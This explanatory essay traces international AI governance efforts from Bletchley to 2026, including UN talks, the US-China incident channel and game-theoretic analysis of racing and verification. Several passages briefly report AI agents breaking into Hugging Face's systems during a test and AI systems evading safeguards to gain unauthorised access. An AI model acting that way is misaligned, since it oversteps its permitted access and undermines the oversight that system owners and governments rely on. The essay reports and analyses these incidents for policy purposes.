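### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments then tried to agree at a series of summits.

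| Summit | Main theme | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers from the most capable models | 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | More than 25 countries, but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain |
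| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

The signatories at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against too much regulation. British officials objected that the Paris statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The United States and Britain both refused to sign, but a text that satisfied one might have put off the other. In New Delhi both the United States and China endorsed a voluntary declaration, though President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

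More countries signed as the texts dealt less with dangerous models, which fits Barrett's theory that treaties with many members require little of them. But the participants had also changed. Britain had invited fewer than thirty countries to Bletchley, and many that came later were more worried about getting access to AI than about containing it. As with the three states and their five faiths, a group's goal can change with its membership even if nobody changes their mind.

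### The dialogue in Geneva

After the Pact for the Future, the UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Internet Had a North Star* that participants agreed that AI needs governing but disagreed completely about what governance should achieve. Some saw AI as a source of economic growth, others as a weapon or a commercial product, and they were divided over whether to accelerate, restrain or share it.

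Representatives of poorer countries wanted computing power, training and a place in the new economy. According to Komaitis, other delegates acknowledged these concerns politely and then returned to their own. Little time was spent on the subjects most likely to cause disagreement, such as military uses, mass surveillance, lost jobs and the power of large companies. The United States and China sent representatives but were reluctant to make commitments, and some of the leading AI developers stayed away.

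Komaitis contrasts AI with the internet, whose builders agreed that any network should be able to connect to any other, even though their governments disagreed bitterly about censorship and privacy. The builders never agreed on what the internet was for, but this technical rule served many purposes, and each of them gained by following it. A network that refuses to connect mostly harms itself, so the rule more or less enforces itself. A company that delays a powerful AI model, however, may lose customers to a rival that does not. The comparison may therefore support a different conclusion from Komaitis's, that AI lacks a rule of this kind more than it lacks a shared purpose.

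### A week at the United Nations

AI was one of the main subjects when the UN General Assembly opened in September. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

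On the same day, 22 leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), launched by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Frontier models are the most capable ones. The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems passed certain levels of capability.

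The signatories came from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The text is not binding, sets no thresholds and does not ask for a slowdown. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Stubb said he would prefer a body within the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but had left this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. He and Støre had avoided two likely objections but left the hardest questions to later talks.

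The next day, Trump told the Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to The Irish Times. The day after that, Kratsios told the Security Council that talks at the UN or elsewhere "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and attacked American efforts to build supply chains that exclude China. Singapore's foreign minister later suggested a UN convention on AI modelled on the climate convention, the treaty under which states negotiated the Kyoto and Paris agreements.

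The institution that the 22 leaders described resembles what Trump said he would resist, so these speeches do not suggest that the speakers misunderstood one another. The panel published its first brief the day before Trump spoke, but the additional shared facts had no visible effect on what he said.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Two days after the Security Council meeting, the United States and China announced a much narrower plan to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' wordings side by side. They are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

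Trump disliked the word "artificial" because he thought it made the technology sound fake, as Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. This mismatch resembled Babel but did no harm, since everyone knew what both texts were about. It could matter more in a later treaty. Researchers already used "superintelligence" in Yudkowsky's much narrower sense, so a limit on "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot or only machines that do not yet exist.

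The channel addresses a communication problem. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Neither side wants an accidental war, so both gain from being believed when they tell the truth.

But a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Suppose Washington finds a Chinese AI agent inside an American power company and thinks an accident 80 per cent likely. If Beijing would say "accident" in either case, its call leaves the estimate at 80 per cent. Now suppose Beijing also hands over technical records, which it could always supply after a real accident but could fake after only one deliberate attack in four. The estimate rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or about 94 per cent. A warning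 sent before Washington noticed anything would also be fairly convincing, because an attacker would have little reason to send one. The channel's value depends on what each side agrees to send through it and how soon. An investor quoted in the same article added that the two governments would have to define an "incident" and decide who would answer the calls.

Trump showed no interest in going further. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries also expected to share good practice in testing models before release.

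Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to let AI launch a major military operation unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi's remarks in more general terms, saying he had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

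The agreement builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more kinds of force but is vaguer, since the two sides could disagree about which operations are "major", or whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is "involved". Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether either side was complying. Each government has its own reasons to keep officers in charge of its weapons, and these may be enough to sustain the promise for now. Those reasons would weaken if machines that acted without waiting for approval began to win battles.

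The rivalry continued alongside these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that the summit produced no major breakthrough. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

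### What each side wants

The title of the American government's AI plan of July 2025 begins "Winning the Race". Trump has repeatedly said that whichever nation leads in AI "wins", and that regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). On this view, the main danger is coming second. The government also objects to international authority in itself, as it did when it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, so it might refuse even a perfectly verifiable treaty if a UN body ran it.

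China says it wants a UN framework that gives all countries access to AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states co-sponsored, according to the state-run Global Times. The newspaper also says that progress depends on the United States dropping its restrictions on Chinese AI. These aims suit a country in second place, since common rules would restrain the leader and open access would help China catch up. The aims may still be sincere, but China risks little by supporting a framework that the United States is certain to block. A framework that required consensus would also give China a veto.

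*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its training methods or its models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to inspectors under the Baruch Plan. The paper also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home.

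The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while encouraging the use of trustworthy AI, and it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. But France and Germany pressed for weaker rules on these models during negotiations because they feared the rules would hurt their own companies. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a wider shift in Europe from safety towards competitiveness, and say that other countries have not copied the EU's rules, though the EU had hoped they would.

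States without frontier laboratories want protection from dangers created elsewhere, but many also depend on American or Chinese companies for the technology. The 22 leaders tried to combine these aims by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. The aims can conflict, because a small state that insisted on strict tests might get new models later than neighbours that said nothing. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worry has made many governments less keen on strict rules.

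The laboratories also call for both cooperation and competition with China, sometimes in a single document. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down for safety reasons. According to ABC News, he wrote that this would need China's cooperation, but also that the United States should slow China's progress by keeping its restrictions on chips. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". OpenAI also says that the United States must protect its lead and that the two countries should cooperate on safety. Amodei, OpenAI's head Sam Altman and the head of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September and called for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

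These positions are consistent if the aim is for everyone to slow down while American companies stay in front. China can understand such an offer and still dislike it, because an equal slowdown would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

### Distrust and rivalry

Two states may fail to slow down together because neither trusts the other, or because each wants to get ahead. Inspectors can help with distrust but may do little about the desire to get ahead. Suppose each state chooses to slow down or race, and the table shows what one of them gets.

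| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State slows down | 3 | 0 |
| State races, and fears AI more than its rival | 2 | 1 |
| State races, and wants the lead above all | 5 | 1 |

If the rival slows down with probability p, the state gets 3p on average by slowing down too. If the state fears AI more than its rival, racing brings it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing down is better whenever p is above one half. Inspections showing that the rival was keeping its word might then be enough to produce an agreement. If the state wants the lead above all, racing brings it 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always more than 3p. Proof that the rival has slowed down then makes racing more tempting. An agreement would need either a penalty of more than 2 for racing alone or detection quick enough for the rival to catch up before the lead was worth much.

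China's resistance to outside inspectors looks like distrust, because a country that let them examine its models could lose secrets even if it meant to comply. Trump's remark about not cooperating while ahead matches the last row of the table almost exactly. Even if the two governments trusted each other more, verification would still be a problem, since software is easier to hide than a uranium plant and private companies hold most of the relevant information.

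A government's row of the table depends on how dangerous it believes AI to be. If American leaders came to think that winning the race carried a high chance of losing control of the winning system, their payoff of 5 would fall, and if it fell below 3 they would want to slow down as long as China did. A dispute that looks like rivalry may therefore rest partly on a disagreement about facts. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly warn that agreements cannot go ahead without a shared basic assessment of the risk.

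### Testing two explanations

Komaitis blames the failure on the lack of a shared goal. A rival explanation is that governments share a fear of what AI could do but cannot find terms they could enforce.

The summits and the Geneva dialogue fit the first explanation fairly well. Their stated aim moved from preventing catastrophe to spreading benefits, and states that wanted computing power had little reason to push for controls on models they did not have. The 22 leaders' call and the agreement between the United States and China fit it less well, because neither required a common goal. Kazakhstan and Denmark have different visions of a good society, but both could support tests and incident reports. The United States and China agreed on a warning channel and on human involvement in military decisions while competing openly for the lead.

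If the second explanation is right, we would expect governments to accept measures that require little of them or that they would want to keep anyway, and to refuse those that need intrusive checks. The United States and China acted this way in September and November. Both governments also name many of the same dangers, including attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control.

But a shared fear has to be strong enough to affect what governments do. Trump said he preferred not to share a lead. He did not say he would slow AI development if he could verify that China was doing the same. The two governments have not publicly negotiated over enforceable limits, so they have not reached the point of disagreeing over details. Fearon's warning applies here, since governments may never propose a limit they expect to be unenforceable. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told reporters before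 the Shenzhen meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Together, rivalry and the lack of enforcement explain the US-China record better than the lack of a shared goal does. The lack of a shared goal does more to explain the wider UN talks, where most governments have no frontier models to limit. A better test would be possible if Washington and Beijing had a reliable way to check how the other trains its models without revealing secrets. If they still refused to discuss limits, poor enforcement could no longer be the main reason.

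### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can break this deadlock. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore, which would probably take a crisis caused by AI. A very visible disaster can weaken vetoes and speed up decisions. After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, states agreed on nuclear safety rules that the Cold War had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks.

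They do not hope for a disaster, and they accept that one might produce bad rules or none. Governments' response to COVID-19, for example, was disjointed. They say the response to a crisis depends on whether people see it as a shared danger, whether anyone's authority to act is accepted, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main parties' incentives align. They therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and building networks between experts. Chatham House adds that crises more often activate existing arrangements than create new ones.

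The cases show that agreement can follow a disaster, but they are weak evidence that it needs one. States agreed to limit CFCs before most of the expected skin cancers had occurred. The first treaties after Chernobyl only required states to notify one another of nuclear accidents and arranged for emergency help. They did not limit the reactors that anyone could build.

The incidents of summer 2026 partly test the argument. Within about ten weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, 22 leaders had called for an international institution, citing AI systems that had evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In the same period, the heads of leading AI companies addressed the Security Council, and the United States and China agreed to a channel for warning each other about accidents, which was also the major powers' first step after Chernobyl.

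The two governments were already considering a formal dialogue on AI two months before the attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 6 May cited by Global Times. The incidents may have brought the agreement forward or added the channel to it, but they cannot explain why the talks began. They also did not change the American position on global governance, which Kratsios had stated in New Delhi in February and repeated in September.

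A supporter of the crisis argument can reply that the incidents were too small, since they killed nobody and most people could go on using AI as before. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because any disaster that fails to produce a treaty can be called too small. If governments wait for a disaster large enough to change their minds, they may be unable to recover from it. Some of those who signed the call or spoke in its favour wanted the institution in place before such a disaster.

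A crisis could also push governments apart. In November Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He saw the danger as a reason for the United States to go faster. If Americans traced a large attack to a Chinese model, or Chinese people traced one to an American model, many more people might decide that their own country should go faster.
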